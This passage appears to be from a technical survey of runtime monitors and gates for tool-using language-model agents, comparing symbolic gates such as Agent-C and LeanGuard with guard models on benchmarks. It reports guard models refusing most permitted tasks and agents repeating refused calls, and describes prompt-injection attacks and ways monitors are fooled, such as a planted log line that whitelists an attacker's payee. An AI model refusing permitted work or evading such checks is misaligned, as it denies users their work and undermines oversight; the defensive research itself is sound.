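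van der Maas and Junges (2025), in *Learning Verified Monitors for Hidden Markov Models*, study this case. A hidden Markov model is a Markov chain whose states the monitor cannot see. Each state produces an observation, and several states can produce the same one. The risk of a trace of observations is the probability that the system is now in a dangerous state, given that trace. The monitor should raise an alarm when the risk exceeds a threshold.

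Their example is a car on a road with icy patches. The sensor distinguishes dry road from ice, but it also reports ice when the car has left the road. After a dry reading followed by an icy one, the car is on ice with probability 9/10 and off the road with probability 1/10. A car on ice stays on ice with probability 1/4 and leaves the road with probability 1/4, while a car off the road stays there. The risk after a second icy reading is therefore

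(9/10 · 1/4 + 1/10) / (9/10 · 1/4 + 9/10 · 1/4 + 1/10) = 13/22 ≈ 0.59

With a threshold of 0.25, an automaton that raises an alarm after two icy readings in a row is correct for traces of up to three observations, and it doesn't have to calculate probabilities while the car is moving.

Van der Maas and Junges also use L* to find such automata. L* needs the correct verdict for each trace it selects, which they calculate from the model. Once L* has a candidate, they test it on a small number of random traces, which quickly exposes crude mistakes. They then search exhaustively for any trace, up to a fixed length called the horizon, on which the candidate misses an alarm or raises a false one. L* uses any trace they find to correct the candidate. If there are none, the candidate is correct up to the horizon.

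The search is over policies, each of which fixes in advance the observation that should come at each step. If the system produces a different observation, it restarts. The probability that it eventually completes the chosen trace in a dangerous state then equals the risk of that trace. An existing tool searches all the policies, using heuristics to avoid trying each trace separately. The underlying problem is coNP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case.

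| System | States in the model | Horizon | States in the monitor | Approximate number of traces | Time to rule out missed alarms | Time to rule out false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuelling | 132 | 10 | 31 | 10²² | 6 s | 6 s |
| Airport | 128 | 10 | 394 | 10¹³ | 1,257 s | 470 s |
| *Snakes and Ladders* | 101 | 16 | 489 | 10¹¹ | 1,439 s | 4,854 s |

When van der Maas and Junges replaced the exhaustive search with up to 100,000 random traces per candidate, the final monitor missed alarms in 6 of 38 benchmarks. Neither method was consistently faster. Allowing either verdict for traces with a risk near the threshold made the monitors two to five times smaller.

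The main limit is the horizon, because the proof does not cover longer traces. Two monitors that agree on every trace up to the horizon may disagree beyond it. Extending the horizon can also be slow. For the three-state road model and a two-state monitor, ruling out false alarms took less than a second with a horizon of 10 but 1,246 seconds with a horizon of 25. The guarantee applies to the automaton, but it also depends on the model. If the real car leaves an icy road more often than the model assumes, the monitor may miss alarms even on short traces.

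### Shields from a learned model

A shield also needs a model of the environment. In *Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments*, Waga, Castellano and colleagues (2022) learn this model while the agent is training. The designer still writes the safety rule, and the algorithm computes the shield by solving the same kind of game as before.

Waga and colleagues first arrange all recorded runs in a tree, where runs share a branch until they differ. The algorithm then merges points that seem to have the same future. Merging applies experience from one situation to another, so the shield can block a dangerous action that the agent has never tried. But early in training, when there are few runs, a standard merging algorithm treats many different situations as the same, and the shield blocks safe actions. Waga and colleagues therefore merge two points only if a long enough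 stretch of behaviour supports it. They also let the shield permit actions that have not been tried in the current situation, since the agent could otherwise learn nothing about them.

Their method assumes that the same inputs always lead to the same output. *Automata Learning meets Shielding* (Tappler, Pranger and colleagues, 2022) allows for chance by learning a Markov decision process from the recorded runs. The algorithm merges two points in the runs unless a statistical test finds a difference in what follows them. The shield blocks an action if its probability of staying safe for a fixed number of steps is too far below that of the best available action. After each batch of training runs, the algorithm learns a new model from all the data and computes a new shield.

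In both studies, the learned shields reduced violations during training but did not eliminate them. Tappler and colleagues start with a single-state model and a shield that permits everything, so the agent has no protection in the first batch. Heck and colleagues' objection to δ-shields would apply to the later shields even if the model were exact.

Rare events remain a problem for the longest time. In Waga and colleagues' version of the water tank, when the valve is open, the level has a 1/4 chance of rising by 2 litres each second. If the agent opens the valve at 94 litres and must keep it open for three seconds, the tank overflows with probability (1/4)³ = 1/64. The chance of seeing no overflow in a hundred such attempts is 21%. A learned model may still recognise the danger by combining rises recorded in separate runs, but only if it has merged the right situations.

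Our assistant's five rules don't need an environment model, so learning one would add nothing to them. But the shield for the rule that the assistant must reply within ten events relies on one. That shield could wait until the eighth event because the model limited customers to two events in a row. Suppose the company takes this limit from 500 recorded runs, and one run in a thousand contains three customer events in a row. The chance that none of the recorded runs shows this is 0.999⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.61. If none does, the shield would wait too long whenever a customer's three events came eighth, ninth and tenth.

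The shield is sound for the learned model, but its soundness for the real system depends on how well the model matches that system. A company can let an agent make its early mistakes in a simulator, where they do no harm, but the model then describes simulated customers. The company could also start with a broad model, such as one that allows five customer events in a row, and narrow it only when it has good evidence. Until then, the assistant would have to reply earlier than necessary.

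### Certifying a learned change to a rule

Learning can also be used to revise the rule itself. The revocation rule blocks all later messages even if the customer gives permission again. Suppose the company adds an eighth event, renew, and uses a learning algorithm to generate a better rule from past runs. The proposed rule should not take effect until a separate program has checked it against requirements that the algorithm cannot change.

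A requirement might be "after a revoke, no send until a renew". To check a proposed automaton, the program follows it and the requirement's automaton through the same events and lists every pair of states they can reach together. The proposed automaton passes if, in every such pair, it permits no event that the requirement forbids. This result holds for traces of every length. Two automata with n and m states have at most nm pairs, so the check is usually quick.

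Suppose in past runs, customers who revoked permission usually renewed it soon after logging in again. The algorithm might infer that a login restores permission. The check would reject this proposal and produce the trace "revoke, login, send".

Jiang and colleagues use a similar loop to learn C-RASP programs. They keep a program only if it fits all the labelled examples and Kind 2 proves that it accepts nothing outside a given specification. When the proof fails, they add the trace that Kind 2 returns to the examples. They found a program that met both conditions for 11 of the 18 languages within 300 seconds.

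A rule that forbids everything would also pass this check. The company therefore needs a second requirement that lists what the new rule must still permit, such as sends after a renewal, and a check that the rule permits everything on that list.

If the rule changes during a run, the new automaton must start in a state that reflects what has already happened. If a customer revoked permission before the change, it has to start in "revoked", so the software must replay the log or translate the old state into a new one. A stricter rule may also forbid something that has already happened. If the company lowers the limit from three transfers to two after the third transfer has gone through, the history is already a bad prefix under the new rule. The company can apply the new limit only to new runs, or state how it treats transfers made before the change.

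## How learned and symbolic monitors compare on language-model agents

Researchers have proposed three kinds of monitor for agents that call tools. A guard model reads the policy in English, the history and the proposed call, then gives a verdict. TemporalGuard maps messages to propositions, and a temporal-logic monitor uses these to reach the verdict. A symbolic gate checks the names, arguments and results of tool calls against formal rules without using a model.

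Most of the tests below compare guard models with symbolic gates. They are also relevant to TemporalGuard because its monitor, like a gate, needs correct labels and rules.

### How Agent-C checks a call

Agent-C, by Kamath and colleagues, is a symbolic gate whose rule language has five basic forms. "Forall" restricts every call to a tool, and "Exists" requires at least one call to it. "Before" requires an earlier call, "After" requires a later one, and "Seq" requires two calls to occur in a given order. Rules can also refer to a call's arguments, to the results of earlier calls, and to facts the software looks up in the company's database.

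The revocation rule is easy to write in this language, as the negation of "Seq" for a revoke and a send. The login rule is harder because "Before", applied to reads and logins, gives only the weaker formula with "once", which permits a read after a logout. A designer could prevent such reads by having the rule look up whether the session is open.

When the agent proposes a call, Agent-C adds it to the trace and translates the trace and the rules into first-order logic, which can make statements about all events or about some event. It then passes the formulas to Z3, a program that determines whether a set of formulas can be true together. Write T for the formula that fixes the events so far, including the proposed call, and R for the rules. The call is acceptable if

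T and R

can both be true, which means that some continuation of the trace satisfies the rules. If no continuation does, the trace is a bad prefix.

Suppose a rule requires an identity check before any order lookup, and the agent's first call is a lookup. T puts the lookup at the first position, and R requires an identity check at an earlier one. No earlier position exists, so Z3 reports a contradiction and the lookup never runs. The formulas can also compare data from different calls, such as the owner of an order and the customer the identity check found. The small tables we used for our five rules cannot do this for an unlimited number of customers.

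After a violation, Agent-C tries to obtain a better call. With an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download, it controls the generation of text directly:

1. The model writes the name of a tool.
2. The model writes the arguments one at a time, and Agent-C checks that each has the right type.
3. Once the call is complete, Agent-C looks up the relevant facts and runs Z3.
4. If Z3 finds a violation, Agent-C deletes the call and samples again, with a penalty on repeating the same violation.
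5. After a fixed number of failures, Agent-C gives the model an error message instead.

Providers of closed models do not expose the token probabilities that this method needs. For those models, Agent-C discards the whole response and prompts the model again, which takes more computation. Kamath and colleagues tested both versions with Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion weights. With direct control, the agent completed 42.1% of retail tasks and wrote about 359 tokens each time Agent-C invoked it, compared with 36.5% and about 600 tokens with repeated prompting. Neither version broke the rules in any run.

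Kamath and colleagues prove that if a trace complies with the rules, it still complies after any call that Agent-C releases. Agent-C releases a call only if Z3 finds the formulas satisfiable, so it refuses the call if Z3 runs out of time. The proof assumes that no other process changes the database. "After" rules get weaker protection. If the session ends before the required later call, Agent-C can report an error, but the earlier call has already taken effect.

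### Agent-C, AgentSpec and DynaGuard

Kamath and colleagues compared Agent-C with DynaGuard, a guard model with 8 billion weights, and with AgentSpec, a rule system in which each rule names a triggering event, a condition and a response. They gave DynaGuard the policy in English and wrote the same policy in the rule languages of Agent-C and AgentSpec. All three systems refused any calls they classified as violations.

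The agents worked on 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks from τ-bench. The researchers added 17 attacks in each domain, in which the simulated user asks for something forbidden, such as the details of another customer's order. They tested three open-weight Qwen3 models, with 8, 14 and 32 billion weights.

Conformance is the share of runs in which the agent kept to the policy. Average conformance across these models, on ordinary tasks and attacks combined, was 37.79% with no guard, 73.8% with DynaGuard, 82.27% with AgentSpec and 100% with Agent-C. The table gives separate results for the largest Qwen3 model. A task counts as completed only if the agent also kept to the policy.

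| Guard | Conformance, retail | Tasks completed, retail | Conformance, airline | Tasks completed, airline | Successful attacks, retail |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.7% | 25.5% | 35.3% | 17.3% | 13.7% |
| DynaGuard | 77.1% | 9.6% | 69.4% | 17.0% | 19.6% |
| AgentSpec | 84.1% | 37.4% | 79.3% | 38.7% | 2.0% |
| Agent-C | 100% | 53.3% | 100% | 35.8% | 0% |

DynaGuard doubled conformance on retail tasks, but the agent completed fewer than half as many of them as it did with no guard. The higher rate of successful attacks with DynaGuard reflects only one more successful attack per round of 17. AgentSpec did much better than DynaGuard, and the agent completed slightly more airline tasks with AgentSpec than with Agent-C.

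The gap between Agent-C and the other two systems may come partly from Agent-C helping the agent find another call after a refusal, and not only from more accurate verdicts. The test with Qwen3-8B indicates that the resampling method affects how many tasks an agent completes. The comparison also included only one guard model, which was small, and a larger model reading the same policy might make fewer errors.

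DynaGuard, which runs a second model, was also the slowest guard. An ordinary task took an average of 333 seconds with no guard, 409 with AgentSpec, 480 with Agent-C and 494 with DynaGuard.

Kamath and colleagues also tested two closed models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5, with and without Agent-C. Without it, Claude followed the policy in 93% of retail tasks and 70% of airline tasks, but in only 24% of retail attacks. The retail attacks succeeded 29% of the time without Agent-C and never with it. According to the abstract of the conference version, Agent-C raised the share of completed tasks from 66.1% to 69.3% for Claude and from 61.0% to 64.3% for GPT-5. Another version of the abstract gives higher figures, but the conference figures agree with the detailed results for the two domains.

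### What a conformance score measures

The researchers score Agent-C on the same rules it enforces. Given the soundness proof, a score of 100% mainly confirms that the software works. If the researchers left a requirement out of the formal rules, Agent-C would not enforce it, and violations of it would not lower the score.

The other two measures are more independent. The benchmark's own tester determines whether the agent did what the customer wanted, and the researchers listed by hand the calls that make each attack a success. But completion also requires conformance, so an unguarded agent that skipped an identity check is counted as failing even if it gave the customer the right result. This definition accounts for some of Agent-C's advantage in completed tasks.

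The meaning of a conformance score also depends on how much the counted rules matter. Xiao and colleagues replayed 4,464 recorded runs from τ²-bench, the successor of τ-bench, and checked them against 37 rules from its policies. Claude 3.7, a model from early 2025, completed 25% to 60% of tasks in all four attempts, depending on the domain, but it completed no task all four times without breaking a rule. However, in 97% to 99% of its successful runs, the agent wrote to the user and called a tool in the same turn, which the policies forbid. Breaking that rule seldom harms anyone, while sending a refund to a thief's account does, but a simple count of violating runs gives both the same weight.

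The five models used to test Agent-C all date from 2025, and newer models may attempt fewer violations. Studies from 2026 give some evidence on whether they do, and also show the drawbacks of gates more clearly.

### A gate with a proof of its own code

*LeanGuard* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) describes a gate built in Lean 4, a programming language that can check mathematical proofs about programs. The gate's rules can use the operators "once", "since" and "previous", so they can express the login rule in full. A designer can also limit an operator to events about one customer or order.

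Before each call, LeanGuard takes a snapshot of the database and derives the facts needed to check the rules. It allows the call only if some rule permits it, every applicable requirement holds, no prohibition applies, and no check ends in an error. Sankar and colleagues prove that this program's verdicts always match the formal meaning of the rules.

LeanGuard records an allowed call before the tool runs, so the agent cannot repeat a single-use operation such as a refund, even if the tool fails to respond. A customer's confirmation applies only to the exact action and arguments the customer saw, and it can be used only once.

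Sankar and colleagues tested five Qwen models, with 0.8 billion to 27 billion parameters, on the retail, airline and telecom tasks of τ²-bench. Each model attempted 278 tasks under each condition. The researchers also had the largest model read the runs and flag any that broke the benchmark's policy.

| | No guard | Refusal without explanation | Refusal with the broken rule and a hint |
|---|---|---|---|
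| Tasks completed | 72.7% | 68.9% | 70.9% |
| Runs flagged by the judge | 9.7% | 5.6% | 6.5% |
| Calls stopped | – | 983 | 719 |
| Stopped actions later carried out correctly | – | 34 | 48 |

When the monitor explained why it refused a call, agents completed slightly fewer tasks, a loss that could be due to chance. The loss was too large to attribute to chance when the monitor gave no reason, and agents often repeated the refused call.

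The 1,390 runs with no guard contained at least 33 calls that changed data and that LeanGuard would have forbidden, spread over 28 runs (about 2%). This rate can't be compared with the much higher violation rates that Kamath and colleagues found, because Sankar and colleagues counted only calls that changed data. Their agents may have made other violations that did not change data.

The second test used DTap, a benchmark of attacks on agents through malicious instructions. LeanGuard reduced the success rate of direct attacks from 57.9% to 5.9%, and that of attacks hidden in tool outputs from 22.3% to 3.8%. But Sankar and colleagues gave the agents read-only permission, so the completion rate on harmless tasks also fell, from 53.1% to 12.5%. The telecom tasks are a fairer test because they rarely require changing data. On those tasks, the completion rate for harmless requests stayed at about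 75%, while the success rate of direct attacks fell from 55.1% to 2.4%.

### When a refusal helps the agent finish its task

A gate can help an agent complete more tasks by preventing mistakes the agent could not undo. *Reason Less, Verify More* (Reddy, Challaram and Basu, 2026) reports this effect in the airline tasks of τ²-bench, where the tools carry out any well-formed call, even if the policy forbids it. With GPT-4o mini as the agent, 78% of failures left the database in a wrong state without an error message.

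Reddy and colleagues put four short programs in front of the agent's tools. The programs check whether the customer's ticket allows a cancellation, whether a baggage change has the right price, whether the agent is trying to change the number of passengers, and whether it has read a record before writing to it. Over 250 runs per condition, these gates raised the success rate from 29.6% to 42.0%. A repetition with three times as many runs gave almost the same gain. The share of tasks that the agent completed in all five attempts rose from 8% to 26%.

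The cancellation gate produced most of the gain. The researchers counted a refusal as correct if the benchmark's reference solution did not include the refused write.

| Gate | Refusals | Correct refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Is the ticket eligible for cancellation? | 161 | 161 |
| Has the agent read the record first? | 90 | 70 |
| Is the baggage change priced correctly? | 42 | 2 |
| Does the number of passengers stay the same? | 9 | 9 |

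Only the rule that the agent must read a record before changing it is temporal, and removing the gate that enforces it did not lower success. The study is therefore good evidence for exact checks before a write, but weak evidence for temporal rules. The audit may also understate the temporal gate's accuracy. If the agent tries to make the correct change without reading the record first, the gate correctly blocks it, but the audit counts the block as an error because the reference solution makes the same change.

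In one task, the user gives false information to obtain a cancellation that the policy forbids. Guarded agents handled this correctly in all 16 runs, while unguarded agents did so in at most one of 16. The gate read the facts from the database, so the user's false claims did not affect its verdict.

The gates helped less elsewhere. They made no clear difference in the retail domain, where the tools already reject many forbidden calls. In one airline task, the agent repeated a refused call until the run failed. With GPT-5.2 as the agent, success rose from 61.2% to 71.6%, and the gates refused calls in 43 of 250 runs. Reddy and colleagues call this result suggestive because they did not repeat it, but the refusals indicate that a stronger model still proposed forbidden changes. The gates are also not sound in our sense, because they allow a call if their own program crashes, whereas LeanGuard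 refuses it.

### Guard models that judge every step

Xiao and colleagues compared their symbolic gate, ContrAgent, with a language model that judged each call. They tested both on SOPBench, in which agents must follow written procedures in seven domains, including banking and healthcare. Gemini 2.5 Flash acted as the agent on 40 tasks in each domain.

| Safeguard | Permitted tasks completed | Forbidden tasks blocked | Extra time per task |
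|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91% | 32% | – |
| Procedure in the agent's prompt | 64% | 94% | 0.9 s |
| Language model as guard | 24% | 98% | 1.3 s |
| ContrAgent | 90% | 98% | 0.1 s |

The guard model blocked as many forbidden tasks as the gate did, but its false blocks made it nearly useless for permitted ones. Ray's live test of judges on AgentDojo found a similar trade-off. Longer procedures made the problem worse. When a procedure had ten or more conditions, agents given it in their prompt completed only 18% of permitted tasks, while ContrAgent kept success at 77% or above at every length.

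This test gives a symbolic gate one advantage, because SOPBench supplies its procedures as structured conditions with exact thresholds, which are easy to turn into formal rules. Few companies have policies in that form. Two of the three researchers also work at Sponsio Labs, and ContrAgent grew out of that company's software.

A guard model also has to choose when to step in. *PASTABench* (Sun, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 language models on this with 1,139 simulated runs in which a danger develops over several turns. Each run has a turn at which the first sign of danger appears, such as a label that marks a file as critical, and a later turn at which continuing would cause irreversible harm. The guard model reads the run turn by turn and decides each time whether to stop the agent. Ideally, it steps in after the first sign but before the harm, and identifies the right kind of risk.

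The best model, GPT-4o, did this in 40.74% of runs, and the average was 28%. On average, the models stopped the agent before any sign of danger in 47% of runs and too late in under 1%. Interventions that were on time but named the wrong risk also lowered the scores, so a company that only needs to stop the agent might find more of the interventions acceptable.

Sun and colleagues also replaced words that suggest danger with neutral ones. The open-weight models then lost most of their ability to intervene correctly, while the leading closed models kept theirs. A monitor that reacts to words such as "critical" will miss a danger that the log describes in ordinary terms. Violations of the revocation rule are hard to spot for this reason, because a send after a revoke can look exactly like one before it.

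These results apply to runs that DeepSeek-R1 wrote and other models labelled. Human reviewers agreed with the labels in about 90% of cases. The newest monitor tested was Gemini 3 Pro, so the results do not cover the strongest models of late 2026.

### What a temporal monitor needs from the log

A symbolic monitor can also produce many false alarms, even when its logic is exact. Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* by replaying recorded agent runs through MonPoly, an established monitor for a temporal logic that can refer to data and elapsed time.

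The researchers wrote five general rules, each requiring approval before a type of risky action, such as deleting data, moving money or sending information out. They applied the rules to AgentDojo runs with GPT-4o as the agent and to STAC, a collection of 483 attacks, each a sequence of tool calls that look harmless until the last one.

| Recorded runs | Runs in which a rule raised an alarm |
|---|---|
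| Successful attacks in AgentDojo | 1,354 of 1,931 (70.1%) |
| Harmless runs in AgentDojo | 36 of 123 (29.3%) |
| Attacks in STAC | 347 of 483 (71.8%) |

The errors came from the logs, not the software, since two other monitors gave the same verdicts on STAC. AgentDojo's user writes one message at the start and never gets a chance to approve anything, so the rule "no transfer without an earlier approval" flags every transfer. On the banking tasks, the five rules flagged 97.4% of successful attacks and 79.2% of harmless runs.

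Of the successful AgentDojo attack runs, 52.4% had an alarm before the final harmful call, and another 17.7% had one at that call, when a gate could still refuse it. The remaining 29.9% had no alarm.

Kekatos and colleagues then tried a rule that uses more of the history. It allows a transfer to payee p only if p has already appeared in the customer's account data:

G ( transfer(p) → once known(p) ), for every payee p

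Distinguishing between payees reduced alarms on harmless banking runs from 44% with the general payment rule to 24%, but it also reduced detection of successful attacks from 79.2% to 70.0%. A fixed list of dangerous tools could not make this distinction, because the same call is acceptable for one payee and suspicious for another.

The rule introduces a new weakness, because an attacker may be able to write to the log it reads. Kekatos and colleagues planted one line that listed the attacker's account as if it came from the customer's records. The monitor's logic still worked correctly, but it relied on this false record, so it treated the attacker as a known payee and raised no alarm in 94% of the 403 banking runs that the rule had previously flagged.

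They fixed this by accepting a payee only from the reply to a lookup the agent itself had made. The planted line then never worked, and the detection and false-alarm rates did not change. An attacker who controls the tool that answers the lookup could still defeat the rule. LeanGuard similarly takes facts from the database and never from text in a tool's output.

Better logs would remove some of the false alarms. In 52.5% of 1,980 recorded runs from τ-bench, the user gave explicit permission before the agent changed any data, so a rule about approvals could tell some permitted changes from forbidden ones. But τ-bench has no runs labeled as attacks, so Kekatos and colleagues could not use it to measure detection.

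### Errors in labels

Kekatos and colleagues labelled tools based on keywords in their names, such as "delete" for a destructive action. They compared these labels with hand labels for 54 tool names. Of the labels the keyword method assigned, 90% were correct, and it assigned 84% of the hand labels. For 47 of the 54 names, it assigned exactly the right set of labels.

Small mistakes in labelling tools changed the monitor's results. An early version took "ack" as a sign of approval and matched it in the names of unrelated Slack tools. It also treated some read-only tools as approvals or payments. Correcting these errors raised detection from 61.6% to 70.1% and reduced alarms on harmless runs from 31.7% to 29.3%. Across four ways of labelling the tools, detection in AgentDojo ranged from 69% to 80%, and alarms on harmless runs from 26% to 44%.

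Tool names are short and fixed, so an engineer can check every label before the system starts. Labelling a customer's words is harder, and TemporalGuard's design depends on it. LeanGuard has the same difficulty with confirmations. In the τ²-bench tests, a language model read the conversation and stood in for a trusted confirmation screen. An audit of flagged runs found that the model had sometimes produced incorrect evidence of consent. The proof of the gate does not cover how this evidence is produced.

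A company can avoid some of these errors by collecting the information differently. For example, a button labeled "confirm this refund of $40" produces a structured event that no model has to interpret.

### Errors in translated rules

Someone also has to turn the English policy into formal rules. Kamath and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write the retail rules for Agent-C. With these rules, Qwen3-8B reached 100% conformance and completed 42.1% of tasks, the same as with handwritten rules. The generated rules contained some unnecessary checks. This result is encouraging, but the test covered only one policy, one agent and ordinary tasks. An attack might exploit an omission in the rules that ordinary customers never encounter.

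Other studies kept people in the process and still found errors. Sankar and colleagues had a model draft LeanGuard's 45 rules for τ²-bench, then reviewed and corrected them by hand. Two of the final rules were stricter than the benchmark's policy, and 164 of the 1,702 calls that LeanGuard stopped broke only those two. In Reddy and colleagues' study, 40 of the baggage gate's 42 refusals blocked changes that the reference solution makes. Because the gate is deterministic, it will repeat such a mistake whenever the same situation arises.

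Xiao and colleagues reduce the risk by having a model choose from a fixed set of tests, such as "this tool was called" or "this amount is below the limit". They then translate each formula back into English for a person to review, and use software to check for rules that contradict one another. Neither step can reveal a requirement that nobody wrote down.

Errors are easier to find in a symbolic gate than in a guard model, because an engineer can look up which rule blocked a call, correct that rule, and replay old logs to see what changes. A guard model takes the policy as written, so no one has to translate it into formal rules, but it may apply the policy differently from one call to the next.

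### Violations spread over steps that each comply

Some violations arise only from several steps combined. Kurady, Grandhi and colleagues (2026) describe four types in *Compositional Policy Violations* and argue that the safeguards around deployed agents would miss them. According to their survey, companies mostly use classifiers for inputs and outputs, rules for single turns, and tools that evaluate single log entries. Checking each step separately, even perfectly, cannot enforce a policy about a total or a sequence.

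The simplest case is a purchasing agent that may spend at most $100 at a time and $250 a day. Three $90 purchases in one day each satisfy the first limit but together cost $270, exceeding the daily limit. This resembles our transfer rule. A gate that keeps a running total blocks the third purchase.

In another case, an insurer requires a manager to review any customer with more than $250,000 in past losses. The first document lists $210,000, so the check passes. A later document adds $75,000, but nobody repeats the check, and the agent issues a quote automatically. A gate on the quote would catch this if it used the latest total. The rule can stay the same, but the check has to come after the last event that can change its result.

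The third case is harder for a formal rule. The insurer requires a senior person to decide any application with three or more serious exceptions. The first step finds four. Later steps correct an address, remove a claim as a duplicate, and judge a difference in floor area to be unimportant, so the final count is one. Each step stays within its authority, but together they keep the application from reaching the senior person.

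Kurady and colleagues propose recomputing the count from the original documents instead of trusting the number the workflow passes on. This works if a program can decide what qualifies as an exception. Deleting a record that a computer stored twice corrects an error, whereas dismissing a difference in floor area is a judgement. A monitor has to tell these apart, but the sequence of tool calls may not contain enough information. A language model could read the documents and label each change as a correction or a judgement, leaving the count to ordinary software, but its labels would need the same scrutiny as any others.

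In their fourth type, each step summarises the previous one, until the final decision is about a case that no longer resembles the original application. A rule could require the last step to consult the original documents, but judging whether a summary has become misleading requires understanding it.

### Harm that depends on meaning

The case for guard models is strongest when the harm depends on what a text means. LeanGuard checks only tool calls, so it cannot stop an agent from giving dangerous advice in a reply. On DTap, attacks whose harm lay in the reply succeeded in 30.2% of customer-service and travel runs with LeanGuard, compared with 41.0% without it. Some medical attacks also still worked, such as those that make the agent ignore an allergy.

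Xiao and colleagues found the same limit when they replayed AgentDojo's attacks. ContrAgent reduced the share of successful attacks from 18.0% to 5.3%, using the benchmark's own information about each task's legitimate recipients. Of the attacks it missed, 82% contained no malicious tool call. In the rest, the agent made a harmful call with arguments that were each legitimate on their own.

Researchers still disagree about how much of this problem symbolic rules can cover. R-Judge is a collection of 571 agent records that people have marked as safe or unsafe. Kekatos and colleagues found that their five general rules detected only 23.6% of the unsafe records and raised false alarms on 16.3% of the safe ones. They concluded that most of the harm in R-Judge, such as leaks of private information or bad advice, does not show in the structure of the calls. Yet ContrAgent detected 87% of the unsafe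 records, and 97% of its alarms were correct.

The two results are compatible because the rules were very different. Xiao and colleagues derived theirs from R-Judge's list of risks, and ContrAgent can search messages for text patterns as well as check calls. Such patterns can work well on the kinds of cases they were written for, but they may miss unexpected phrasing, as a guard model that relies on keywords does. AgentAuditor, in which a language model judges each record with the help of stored examples, did even better on the same records.

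A company can use a guard model for the text of replies and a symbolic gate for tool calls. For our assistant, the gate would enforce all five rules, and the guard model would look for harmful advice or disguised requests for customer data. If the guard model can only add refusals, its misses cannot weaken the gate. Its false blocks would still accumulate, and in the tests on SOPBench and AgentDojo, false blocks were a larger practical problem than misses.
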